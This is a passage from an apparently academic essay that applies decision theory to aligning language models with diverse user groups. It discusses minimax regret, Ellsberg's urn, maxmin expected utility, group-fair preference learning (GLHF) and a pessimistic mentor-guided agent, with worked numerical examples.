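| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.1 | 1.0 | – | 0.90 |

None of the four criteria selects E, but the minimax-regret choice among single responses changes from C to D. The other three criteria select the same responses as before. If choices are reliable, A still beats every other response with 60%. B has an average utility of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for E. The worst-off group gets 0.5 from D and 0.1 from E.

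The new pick is D because each group's best response is now worth 1.0. Each group's regret is therefore 1 minus its utility, so minimizing the largest regret is now the same as maximizing the lowest utility.

If lotteries are possible, E does get some probability. Minimax regret and the worst-off-group criterion then both accept, for instance, a policy that answers B 56% of the time and E 44%, which gives each group 0.55. Adding E therefore changes the choice under the worst-off-group criterion too, but only because the new policy uses E, whereas under minimax regret E can reverse the order of C and D without being used.

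This matters more for language models than for a ballot with four candidates, because nobody has a complete list of possible responses. N's benchmark is the best response anyone has found for N. If a developer searches harder on N's behalf, or someone proposes an extreme response that N would love, the shared policy shifts toward N.

Defenders of the criterion reply that the benchmark should depend on what is feasible. Before E was available, response C gave N 70% of the most it could get. With E available, C gives N only 35%, so N has a much stronger complaint. A critic will answer that C and D still give everyone what they gave before. The two sides disagree about whether a fair complaint depends only on what people get or also on what they could have got. The defense works only if E is an option. If the developer would refuse to give a response to anyone, that response is not evidence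 of what N is missing, so the developer should decide which responses count before computing the benchmarks.

### What the axioms give up and what they gain

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied such rules by asking which axioms each one satisfies. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate a later version of Milnor's axioms. With groups in place of states, minimax regret and the worst-off-group criterion share these:

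- The criterion ranks all policies on a given list, without cycles.
- The names of the groups and policies don't matter.
- A policy that is better for every group ranks higher.
- If one policy ranks at least as high as another throughout a series of ever smaller changes in utility, it still does in the limit.
- Splitting a group into two groups with identical utilities changes nothing.
- A coin toss between two equally ranked policies ranks at least as high as either.

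The axioms about names and splitting leave no room for group size, which is why expected satisfaction doesn't satisfy the whole set.

The two criteria differ on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a policy to the list never change the ranking of those already on it. The worst-off-group criterion satisfies this requirement. Minimax regret satisfies it only when no group prefers the new policy to everything already on the list. This weaker version of independence allows the switch from C to D because E is the single best response for N. It rules out a switch caused by adding a response worth 0.4 to M and 0.1 to N.

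In exchange, minimax regret satisfies a stronger condition about events outside the developer's control. Suppose that half of all requests go to an older system whose answers are worth 0 to M and 0.5 to N, so the developer's choice affects only the other half. C now gives M an average of 0.375 and N an average of 0.425 across all requests, while D gives them 0.25 and 0.50. The worst-off-group criterion switches from D to C, although nothing has changed in the half that the developer controls. Minimax regret still selects C, because the older system halves every regret without changing their order.

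Puppe and Schlag prove that, given the shared axioms, only the worst-off-group criterion combines full independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weaker condition about outside events, which applies only when the event gives every group the same utility. Only minimax regret combines the stronger condition about outside events with the weaker version of independence. No rule can satisfy both strong conditions, because it would have to be identical to two different criteria.

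The proofs also need the groups' possible utilities to overlap over some range. In the running example, M's utilities run from 0.5 to 1 and N's from 0 to 0.5, so the two ranges share only the value 0.5. If no other response were possible, the axioms would no longer single out one rule. When the ranges share no value, even a rule that ignores one of the groups can satisfy the axioms. A possible response like E creates the overlap.

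In his book, Savage already lists the objection that the minimax rule "does not generate a simple ordering". Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this defect to detect ambiguity. Someone who assigns a probability to every state ranks acts the same way by expected regret as by expected utility, because the expected value of the best payoff is the same for every act. New options can't change that ranking, so a person who switches from C to D when E appears is not relying on a single set of probabilities.

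### Elicitation, treatment choice and other meanings of regret

TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends Savage's rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision after the fact, and notes that policy analysts at RAND use it often. The rule also has two technical uses for language models.

Craig Boutilier and colleagues used minimax regret for preference elicitation, in which a system learns what one user wants by asking questions. The states are the utility functions that fit the user's answers so far. The system recommends the option whose largest regret is smallest, and keeps asking until that regret is low enough, since further questions can improve the recommendation by at most that amount. If a user might be type M or type N, recommending C risks a regret of 0.25. A reliable answer to "A or D?" reveals the type and brings the regret to zero.

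Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, also use comparisons, about 40 per participant, to narrow down the possible utilities. They then optimize a policy for the participants' combined utility and score it by the ratio of what it achieves to what would have been possible with hindsight. Current US policy for allocating hearts scores 66%, and their policy scores 95%.

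The second use is treatment choice, where many researchers follow the economist Charles Manski. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so even a perfect trial may only put bounds on the share of patients who benefit. Suppose the bounds are 30% and 80%, and each patient gains 1 if the treatment helps and loses 1 otherwise. Treating everyone loses an average of 0.4 per patient if the true share is 30%, while treating nobody forgoes an average gain of 0.6 if the true share is 80%. Minimax regret therefore favors treating everyone, even though treating nobody would maximize the worst-case payoff.

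Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, derive the general rule of treating when the midpoint of the bounds exceeds the share at which treatment breaks even. Here the midpoint is 55% and the break-even share is 50%. Their policies treat either all or none of the patients with the same characteristics. If a doctor could treat a random 60% of such patients, the largest regret would fall to 0.24, for the same reason that mixing B and C helps. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, instead maximize either the lowest possible average outcome or the lowest possible improvement.

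"Regret" has other meanings in machine learning. In online learning, where an algorithm makes a decision in every round, regret is usually how much worse the algorithm does over all rounds than the best fixed choice in hindsight. An algorithm can have low regret in this sense and still serve a minority badly.

Some papers on preference training use "regret" in yet another sense. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, assume that people judge a step in a chain of reasoning by how far it falls short of the best way to continue. Their method minimizes that shortfall and doesn't involve user groups or a worst case.

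### Ratios instead of differences

In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues also compared each group with its own best policy, but by ratio. A group's distortion is the average utility it would get from its best fixed lottery, divided by the average utility it actually gets. In the running example, the larger of the two groups' ratios is 2.5 for B, 1.43 for C and 2 for D. A has no finite ratio because it gives N no utility. C again has the lowest.

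A ratio depends on where the zero of a group's utility scale is set, but not on the scale's unit. For example, adding 1 to all of N's utilities would change the choice by ratio from C to B. Regret depends on the unit but not on the zero. A developer who trusts neither the units nor the zeros can compute the choice by each method and see whether they agree.

Brodkey and colleagues let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to, rather than looking for the best compromise for everyone. Their simplest example has two equally common types of user and two responses. The first type values the responses at 1 and 0, the second at 0 and 1. Any single lottery used for both types has an average utility of 0.5. A policy that depends on the user's type gives everyone a utility of 1, which doubles the average and lowers the distortion for the whole population to one half.

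When the groups don't overlap, a developer can simply run NLHF within each one. Real users belong to several groups at once and still get only one lottery each. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most of them with very little data. Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) avoids training a policy for every combination. It keeps one lottery and one weight for each group and processes users one at a time:

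1. A user arrives, and the algorithm averages the lotteries of that user's groups according to their weights and current learning rates. The result is the current policy for that user.
2. The user compares two responses. In the active version, the current policy supplies one of them and the algorithm draws the other at random from the rest.
3. Each of the user's groups shifts its lottery toward the winner and away from the loser, within a KL limit around the reference policy.
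4. A group gains weight if its own lottery would have done better in the comparison than the current policy, and loses weight if it would have done worse.

The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds. Serving it requires keeping every past state, a drawback it shares with SPO. This is practical for a short list of responses to one prompt, the case GLHF handles, but not for a large neural network.

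Each group gets its own version of the worst-case-opponent guarantee. Within every group on the list, no single lottery has an average margin of more than ε over the policy. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same β for everyone, each group also gets at least the share of its best average utility that NLHF guarantees for the whole population, minus a term for sampling error. That share is 39% at β = 5. If a group's members all have the same favorite, as in M and in N, the loss shrinks toward zero as data accumulate.

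The error ε shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, so small groups have the weakest guarantee. The constants in the proof are large. With four options, six groups and a KL limit of 0.5, a group that makes up 14% of users would need a total of about 1.35 million comparisons to reduce ε to 0.1 with 95% confidence.

The list of groups should include the group of all users. Otherwise a policy can meet the guarantee by serving users who belong to more than one group. Suppose three equally common kinds of user all value one response at 1 and another at 0. One group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives the good response only to the second kind achieves half of the best average in each group, but only a third of it in the whole population.

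### Tests on coffee ratings and synthetic readers

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on a survey in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to utilities from 0 to 1 and set aside a sample for choosing groups, which left 3,369 respondents. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. The algorithms were given no ratings, only one simulated comparison per respondent, in which the higher-rated coffee always won. The KL limit meant that no coffee could be served more than about 73% of the time.

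The second study used six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of them wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, rated each answer while playing sixteen personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Brodkey and colleagues combined these ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents.

The table shows the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over many runs on respondents held out of training.

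| Policy | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained uniform lottery | 1.12 | 1.74 |

GLHF with everyone in one group did about as badly as NLHF, so almost all of the improvement came from knowing the users' groups. Active sampling helped only slightly. With noisier choices, at β = 4, GLHF still did better than NLHF (1.09 compared with 1.27 for coffee).

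For the coffee drinkers as a whole, NLHF had a distortion of 1.005, so it almost matched the best single lottery for the population. Yet several subgroups would have been better off with the untrained lottery. Compared with NLHF, GLHF most helped older people, women and people with little expertise. These groups' preferences between pairs of coffees tended to be the opposite of the majority's. When Brodkey and colleagues loosened the KL limit, NLHF improved for the population and got worse for these three groups.

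We should expect this from a guarantee about the average win rate. In the running example with reliable choices, a uniform lottery over the four responses would give N 0.26, while the maximal lottery gives it nothing. On the question about the sky, training helped even the worst-served group, probably because everyone does better without the wrong answers.

The experiments are weaker evidence of how large the benefit would be in a real product. Brodkey and colleagues chose several of the groups because those groups disagreed with the majority, and they compared GLHF only with methods that ignore groups. The ratios also depend on treating the lowest rating as zero utility. With about 3,000 comparisons, the formula for ε gives a value above 1 for the smallest coffee group. No margin can exceed 1, so only the experiment, not the theorem, supports the good result for that group.

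GLHF can't help a developer who doesn't know which groups users belong to or who wants one behavior for everybody. That developer can still compare the trained policy with the untrained lottery by measuring each group's satisfaction before and after training. This shows whether a policy that wins overall has left some groups worse off.

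## Choosing under unknown probabilities

Up to now, group M has made up 60% of users. A developer about to launch in new countries may not know what share of future users will belong to M. If we call that share m, the average utility of each response is a straight line in m:

| Response | Average utility | At m = 0.4 | At m = 0.8 | Best when m is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | m | 0.40 | 0.80 | above 0.667 |
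| B | 0.2 + 0.7m | 0.48 | 0.76 | between 0.5 and 0.667 |
| C | 0.35 + 0.4m | 0.51 | 0.67 | between 0.375 and 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | below 0.375 |

A developer who can assign a probability to every possible m can still choose by expected satisfaction. Only the mean of m matters, because each option's expected satisfaction is a straight line in m. If every share between 0.4 and 0.8 is equally likely, the mean is 0.6 and the developer picks B.

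The assumption that every share is equally likely faces an objection from the economist John Maynard Keynes, which Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) recount in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. Suppose we know only that a one-pound weight has a volume between 1 and 3 cubic inches. Treating all volumes as equally likely contradicts treating all densities as equally likely. The developer has the same problem. A share between 0.4 and 0.8 means that there are between 2/3 and 4 users from M for every user from N. If every *ratio* in that range is equally likely, the mean of m is 0.670, and the developer picks A.

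### Wald's maximin and Savage's sure-thing principle

Wald proposed choosing without probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote his view that a minimax solution is reasonable when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. Wald's rule chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. In terms of utility, this means maximizing the worst-case payoff, a rule called maximin. If m could be anything from 0 to 1, maximin selects D, as the worst-off-group criterion does.

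Maximin often leaves several options tied. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) applies it to people who know nothing about each other's preferences. In one example, two people try to meet at one of four places on a street. The first will go to one end or the other, depending on preferences the second doesn't know. Wherever the second person goes, they might miss each other, so maximin ranks all four places equally, including the two in the middle, where a meeting is impossible. Nehama breaks such ties by choosing the option with the best possible outcome, which rules out the middle. In the running example, B, C and D tie if there may also be a third group that values every response at 0.1. Nehama's rule then picks B because its best outcome is 0.9.

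Savage took the opposite approach and derived probabilities from choices. His best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle. Suppose a product may or may not launch in a second country, and two policies would do equally well after a launch. The choice between them should then depend only on how they do without a launch, not on how well both would do after one. Under another axiom, the size of the prize shouldn't affect which event a person would rather bet on. Anyone whose choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms acts as if they maximized expected utility, with one utility function and a single probability for each event.

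### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many reasonable people make and that break these axioms. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and each of four bets pays $100 on certain colors:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
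| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People typically prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. Bets 1 and 4 have known chances of winning, 1/3 and 2/3 respectively. The chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 2/3 for bet 2 and from 1/3 to 1 for bet 3.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. There are only two prizes, so a person who maximizes expected utility picks the bet with the higher probability of winning. Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 means P(red) > P(black). Preferring bet 4 to bet 3 means P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality.

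The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. Bets 1 and 2 pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do bets 3 and 4. The second pair differs from the first only in that shared payoff, so the preference shouldn't reverse.

Ellsberg thought that people who choose this way act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst. Later experiments confirmed the typical pattern, according to Machina and Siniscalchi, but its strength is disputed. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the known probability at which people become indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on an unknown color. They found ambiguity aversion only as a secondary phenomenon. The assumption that people treat the unknown colors as equally likely predicted most choices better.

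### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler explain Ellsberg's pattern by supposing that a person considers a set of probability distributions and values each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. For the urn, the set might contain every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. With a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the four bets are then worth 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which matches the typical choices. A much smaller set would also match them, as long as it includes one distribution that gives black a probability below 1/3 and another that gives it a probability above 1/3.

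To say which choices follow this rule, they use axioms about acts, where an act gives a result for every state of the world. In the running example, the state is the group that the next user belongs to, and m is the unknown probability that this group is M. Response B is the act that gives 0.9 if the user is from M and 0.2 if the user is from N. D is a constant act, since it gives 0.5 in either state. A mixture of two acts tosses a coin within each state. These are the axioms:

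- *Weak order.* The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons never form a cycle.
- *Continuity.* If f is better than g and g is better than h, then f mixed with a small enough chance of h is still better than g, and h mixed with a small enough chance of f is still worse than g.
- *Monotonicity.* An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- *Certainty-independence.* Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the person prefers.
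- *Uncertainty aversion.* If two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- *Non-degeneracy.* The person isn't indifferent between all acts.

Standard expected utility theory requires independence for mixtures with any act, not just constant ones. The running example shows why an ambiguity-averse person would reject that. If m lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the lowest expected utility is 0.51 for C and 0.48 for B, so the person prefers C. Mixing each equally with E, the response from the discussion of regret that was worth 0.1 to M and 1.0 to N, changes the minimums to 0.475 for C and 0.52 for B, so the preference reverses. B does best when M is large and E when M is small, so mixing them partly cancels the risk of each. Mixing with D can't have this effect, because D is worth the same in both states. The minimums are then 0.505 for C and 0.49 for B, so the person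 still prefers C.

Uncertainty aversion is a preference for hedging. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 to someone who considers every proportion possible and judges each bet by its worst case. Choosing between the two bets by a fair coin flip wins half the time whether the ball drawn is black or yellow, so the chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow.

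Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person satisfies these axioms exactly when they rank acts by

V(f) = min over P in 𝒞 of E_P[u(f)],

where u is a utility function and 𝒞 is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every average of its members. The choices determine 𝒞 uniquely. For the proof, they describe each act by its list of utilities, one for each state, and assign to the list the sure utility that the person finds equally good. By certainty-independence, adding a constant to every utility on the list adds the same constant to this number, and halving every utility halves it. By uncertainty aversion, the number for the average of two lists is at least the average of their numbers. Any function with these properties is the minimum of a family of weighted averages, and monotonicity guarantees that the weights are probabilities.

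The theorem doesn't specify which set to use. In the running example, every response is worth at least as much to M as to N, so the smallest possible m is always the worst case and the upper limit has no effect. Maxmin expected utility picks C if m is between 0.4 and 0.8, but D if m is between 0 and 1. A survey that raised the lower limit from 0.35 to 0.4 would change the choice from D to C, while one that lowered the upper limit from 0.8 to 0.5 would not affect it.

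The set also reflects both what a person knows and how cautious they are. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, note that a larger set can mean less information or more aversion to ambiguity. A developer who picks D may know very little about future users or may be very cautious.

### Less extreme rules

Ellsberg's own rule takes a best estimate of the probabilities and a degree of confidence ρ in it. It gives weight ρ to the expected utility under the estimate and weight 1 − ρ to the lowest expected utility under any distribution that still seems reasonable. Suppose the developer's estimate of m is 0.6, but any share seems reasonable. The rule picks B if ρ is above 0.83, C if ρ is between 0.625 and 0.83, and D if ρ is below 0.625. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that this is maxmin expected utility over a smaller set of distributions, each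 of which mixes the estimate, with weight ρ, and a reasonable distribution, with weight 1 − ρ.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes. Applied to a set of distributions, his idea gives α-maxmin expected utility:

V(f) = α · min over P in 𝒞 of E_P[u(f)] + (1 − α) · max over P in 𝒞 of E_P[u(f)].

At α = 1, this rule is maxmin. When m lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the rule picks C for α above 0.75, B for α between 1/3 and 0.75, and A for α below 1/3. At α = 1/2, where it picks B, every response is worth exactly what it would be worth at m = 0.6, so the developer acts as if m were known to be 0.6.

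Machina and Siniscalchi show that choices don't separate α from 𝒞, which makes it hard to read α as a person's caution and 𝒞 as their information. For example, with two groups, setting α to 2/3 and letting one group's share range from 0 to 1 gives every policy the same value as plain maxmin with that share ranging from 1/3 to 2/3.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) avoid extremes altogether. In their smooth model, the person has a probability distribution μ over the possible distributions P, and evaluates an act by

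V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_P[u(f)])].

If φ is a straight line, the model is ordinary expected utility. If φ curves downward, a possible low average counts for more than an equally likely high one. For example, if φ(x) = −exp(−γx) and m is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, B ranks higher when γ is below about 5, and C ranks higher above that. A higher γ means more aversion to ambiguity, and as γ grows, the model approaches maxmin.

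Variational preferences, due to Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), allow every distribution but penalize the implausible ones:

V(f) = min over P of { E_P[u(f)] + c(P) }.

The penalty c(P) is low for plausible distributions and high for implausible ones, so an implausible distribution determines an act's value only if the act does very badly under it. Maxmin is the case where c is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. For the running example, let the penalty be s · (m − 0.6)², so that a share of 0.6 is the most plausible. The rule picks B if s is above 2.75, C if s is between 0.44 and 2.75, and D if s is below 0.44. c is also often a multiple of the KL divergence from a reference distribution. RLHF uses a KL penalty of the same form to keep the policy close to a reference policy, whereas here the penalty limits how pessimistic the rule is.

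The table compares the rules on two ranges of m. For the smooth model, the two ends of each range are equally likely.

| Rule | m from 0.4 to 0.8 | m from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | C | D |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.9 | C | D |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.5 | B | B and C tie |
| Smooth model, γ = 10 | C | D |
| Smooth model, γ = 2 | B | C |

The range of m usually affects the choice more than the rule does. None of these rules can pick D on the narrower range, however cautious the developer is, because C is better at every share in it. If m were between 0.55 and 0.65, every rule in the table would pick B. A developer who is unsure which rule to adopt may therefore do better to learn more about m. If 240 of 400 randomly chosen users belong to M, a 95% confidence interval for their share runs from about 0.55 to 0.65. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes how, in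 general, the distributions in the set become more alike as evidence accumulates, until taking the minimum makes no difference. But a sample of today's users is little help in predicting who will arrive after a launch in another country, so the developer has to use judgment for that part of the range.

Someone also has to choose α, γ or s. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) argue that an AI agent that represents a user should copy that user's attitude to risk, while the developer should set or tightly limit the attitude of one that serves as a tool. They count ambiguity aversion among these attitudes. Uncertainty about m concerns the whole population, so there is no single user whose attitude the model could copy, and the developer has to decide.

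### Objections from choices over time

The examples so far involve one decision. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only in such cases, and lead to absurd behavior once people learn things between decisions. An earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), gives several examples, which we can restate for Ellsberg's urn with a prize worth 10 units of utility.

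A person with maxmin preferences values bet 4, on black or yellow, at 6.67 and bet 3, on red or yellow, at 3.33. Suppose they learn, after the draw but before their final choice, that the ball isn't yellow. Bet 4 is now a bet on black, and bet 3 is a bet on red. If they update every distribution in their set, the probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and that of black is between 0 and 2/3. They now prefer bet 3, although they had planned to take bet 4 and both bets would have won if the ball had been yellow.

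This reversal can cost them money. Suppose bet 3 is free, but the right to choose later between bets 3 and 4 costs a small fee. A person who doesn't foresee the reversal pays the fee, planning to take bet 4, but then switches to bet 3. They end up with bet 3 minus the fee, which is worse than taking bet 3 for free, whatever color comes up.

A person who does foresee the reversal would rather choose without knowing whether the ball is yellow, since they would then take bet 4. They would pay up to 3.33 to avoid this free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who refused to look at data for this reason should be embarrassed.

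The remaining possibility is to stick to the plan regardless. But then money already spent can affect the choice. Suppose a person can pay up front to receive 10 if the ball is yellow, and will choose between red and black if it isn't. If the price is 3, they pay and plan to bet on black, because this guarantees 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. If the price is 4, the same plan would guarantee only 2.67, so they don't pay and plan to bet on red, which guarantees 3.33. When they learn that the ball isn't yellow, they have the same information and the same two bets in both cases, but they bet on black in the first and red in the second.

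Marciano Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these are trade-offs rather than absurdities. Ideally, a choice would depend only on what can still happen, and people would carry out their plans. A theory can have both properties only if it restricts which attitudes to ambiguity it allows, so anyone who wants to model ambiguity has to give up something. Siniscalchi agrees that failing to foresee one's own reversal isn't rational. But in his view, people who avoid information still value it. They avoid it because they value commitment more and have no other way to commit. He accepts Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, that a choice is rational if people stand by it after seeing the analysis, but denies that everyone would fail it.

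This reply is more convincing for a trained model than for a person at an urn, because training can commit the model to a policy. In a version of the urn made of user requests, one third come from users of type R and the rest from types K and Y in unknown proportions. The model recognizes type Y and always satisfies it, but it can't tell R from K and has to choose an answer that suits only one of them. If it always gives K's answer, it satisfies two thirds of all users, whatever the proportions. If it always gives R's answer, it might satisfy only one third. Maxmin applied to all requests together therefore favors K's answer. But a model that applied maxmin separately to each request it couldn't classify would give R's answer, because the chance that such a request comes from R is at least 1/3, while the chance that it comes from K could be zero.

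So a developer who wants to be cautious about unknown shares should apply the rule to the policy as a whole and train the model to follow the resulting policy. The developer then has no reason to avoid building a classifier for Y. The conflict can return when the developer retrains the model on new data, because nothing binds them to the old plan.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories don't show Ellsberg's choices to be rational. He proposes that people facing ambiguity should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity, and argues that robust choices legitimately depend on which options are available. Minimax regret also depends on the available options, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude it from their criticism.

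They also offer an explanation of why people dislike ambiguous bets. Outside the laboratory, the person offering a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them, so suspicion is a sensible habit. People then carry this habit into experiments where nobody can change the odds. On this view, caution about unknown probabilities is rational when an opponent can influence them but a mistake when no one can. Both cases occur with language models. When a developer enters a new country, no opponent chooses the mix of users there to cause the developer trouble, but an organized group could flood a feedback system to make itself look like a majority.

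### Whether randomizing is a hedge

With only the four original responses, randomizing doesn't help a developer who uses maxmin expected utility. All four have their worst case at the smallest m, so the best lottery is the best single response at that m. Adding E changes this because E does better when m is small. The mixture of B and E from the discussion of regret gives both groups 0.55, so its average utility is 0.55 for every m. When m is between 0.4 and 0.8, C guarantees only 0.51.

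Whether this guarantee holds depends on when the coin is tossed. Suppose a developer tosses a coin once and ships a model that always gives the chosen response. Before the toss, the expected average is 0.55 for any m. After the toss, the average depends on m again, and could be as low as 0.48 if every user gets B or 0.28 if every user gets E. Similarly, a person who tosses a coin to choose between black and yellow ends up with a bet on one color, which they valued at 0.

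Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom concerns coins tossed after the state is settled. Machina and Siniscalchi explain that Anscombe and Aumann, whose framework the axiom uses, assumed that it doesn't matter whether the coin is tossed before or after the state is settled. Anscombe and Aumann also assumed that people evaluate a coin tossed first by expected utility. Together with their weaker assumptions, these two imply that a person assigns a single probability to each state, which rules out ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse person must therefore reject at least one of the two assumptions. If they keep expected utility for coins tossed first, such a coin gives them no hedge.

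A model that answers many users avoids much of this dispute, because it tosses a new coin for each request. With 10,000 independent requests, the standard error of average satisfaction is about 0.004, so the average will be very close to 0.55 whatever share of the users belongs to M. The population's actual results are therefore hedged, whatever one thinks about a single toss. The hedge would fail if the draws weren't independent, for instance if the system stored its first response to a prompt and returned it to everyone.

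The hedge protects a developer who cares about average satisfaction and doesn't know m. Like the lottery that minimizes regret, it doesn't protect individual users, and it gives no user a reason to prefer it to a response they like.

### What ambiguity aversion implies for the preference game

The worst-case-opponent criterion maximizes a minimum, as maxmin expected utility does, but it isn't a form of caution under ambiguity. Bariletto and colleagues describe maxmin expected utility as a game against a malignant Nature, which picks the state after the person has chosen an act. In the preference game, the opponent picks a rival policy instead. The criterion takes the win rates as known, so the developer isn't uncertain about how that policy would do.

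If the developer knows the utilities and knows that m is 0.6, the set 𝒞 contains a single distribution, so maxmin expected utility reduces to ordinary expected utility and picks B. The preference game with reliable choices picks A, but even a developer who is strongly averse to ambiguity has no reason to prefer A in this case.

The opponent could be a real competitor who will study the model and release whatever beats it. The game then describes the developer's situation, and by Al-Najjar and Weinstein's standard, caution is a rational response to someone who can influence the outcome. But this argument applies to a developer who wants to win comparisons, and it doesn't show that caution makes users better off.

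The game's solution changes when the population itself is ambiguous. Suppose again that m is between 0.4 and 0.8 and that choices are reliable. The policy with the best guarantee over all rivals and all shares in that range answers A 75% of the time and D 25%. It wins at least 42.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The policy is cautious only because of the range of m, not because of the rival. It still gives N a utility of only 0.125, while C, which maxmin expected utility picks for the same range, gives N 0.35.

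The relevant ambiguity may be about utilities, since comparisons reveal them so poorly. Suppose the developer knows every user's ranking and that each user values their favorite response at 1 and their least favorite at 0, but doesn't know the values in between. In the worst case, every user values all responses except their favorite at 0. A response's guaranteed average utility is then the share of users who rank it first, so maxmin picks the response that the most users rank first. In the running example, that is A, which is also the choice in the preference game.

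The agreement between maxmin and the preference game is a coincidence. Suppose 40% of users rank three responses x, z, y, another 35% rank them y, z, x, and the other 25% rank z first. Then 60% of users prefer z to x and 65% prefer z to y, so the preference game picks z. Maxmin picks x, which the most users rank first. In this setting, aversion to ambiguity about utilities therefore supports plurality voting, which few people would recommend for a language model.

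The distortion bounds of Gölz and colleagues, which also allow for unknown utilities, provide a better worst-case argument for the preference game. But distortion compares a policy with the best one for the same population, so it resembles minimax regret more than maxmin expected utility.

### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that applies maxmin to uncertainty about the world. It learns from rewards and assigns a probability to each of many world-models, which predict what will happen after each action. At every step, it selects the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of the selected models and follows the policy for which this value is highest.

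A higher fraction makes Cohen and Hutter's rule more pessimistic. Suppose a developer gives m = 0.7 a probability of 50%, m = 0.6 a probability of 30%, m = 0.4 a probability of 15%, and m = 0.2 a probability of 5%. The mean is 0.6, so expected utility picks B. At a fraction of 75%, Cohen and Hutter's rule keeps the first two values and also picks B. At 90%, it keeps the first three and picks C. At 99%, it keeps all four and picks D.

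An agent this cautious rarely tries anything new, so it can't easily find out that an action is safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities. If the modeled mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers to the mentor whenever its worst-case value is zero.

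They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that the agent can be made pessimistic enough that its probability of ever being the first to cause a particular event is as close to zero as desired. This holds for any event from a suitable class, such as a kind of accident that has never happened, and the designers don't have to describe the event to the agent. The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models, and in general the agent requires too much computation to build.

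The agent recalculates its plan at every step without considering that it will do so again. Economists would call this naive, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example of the wasted fee shows how this kind of planner can go wrong. Cohen and Hutter's guarantees still hold because they concern the agent's long-run performance and the events it avoids, and don't require its plans to be consistent over time. But more pessimism isn't always better. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which agents that always assumed the worst possible result did more harm than good.

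## Treating disagreement among people as uncertainty

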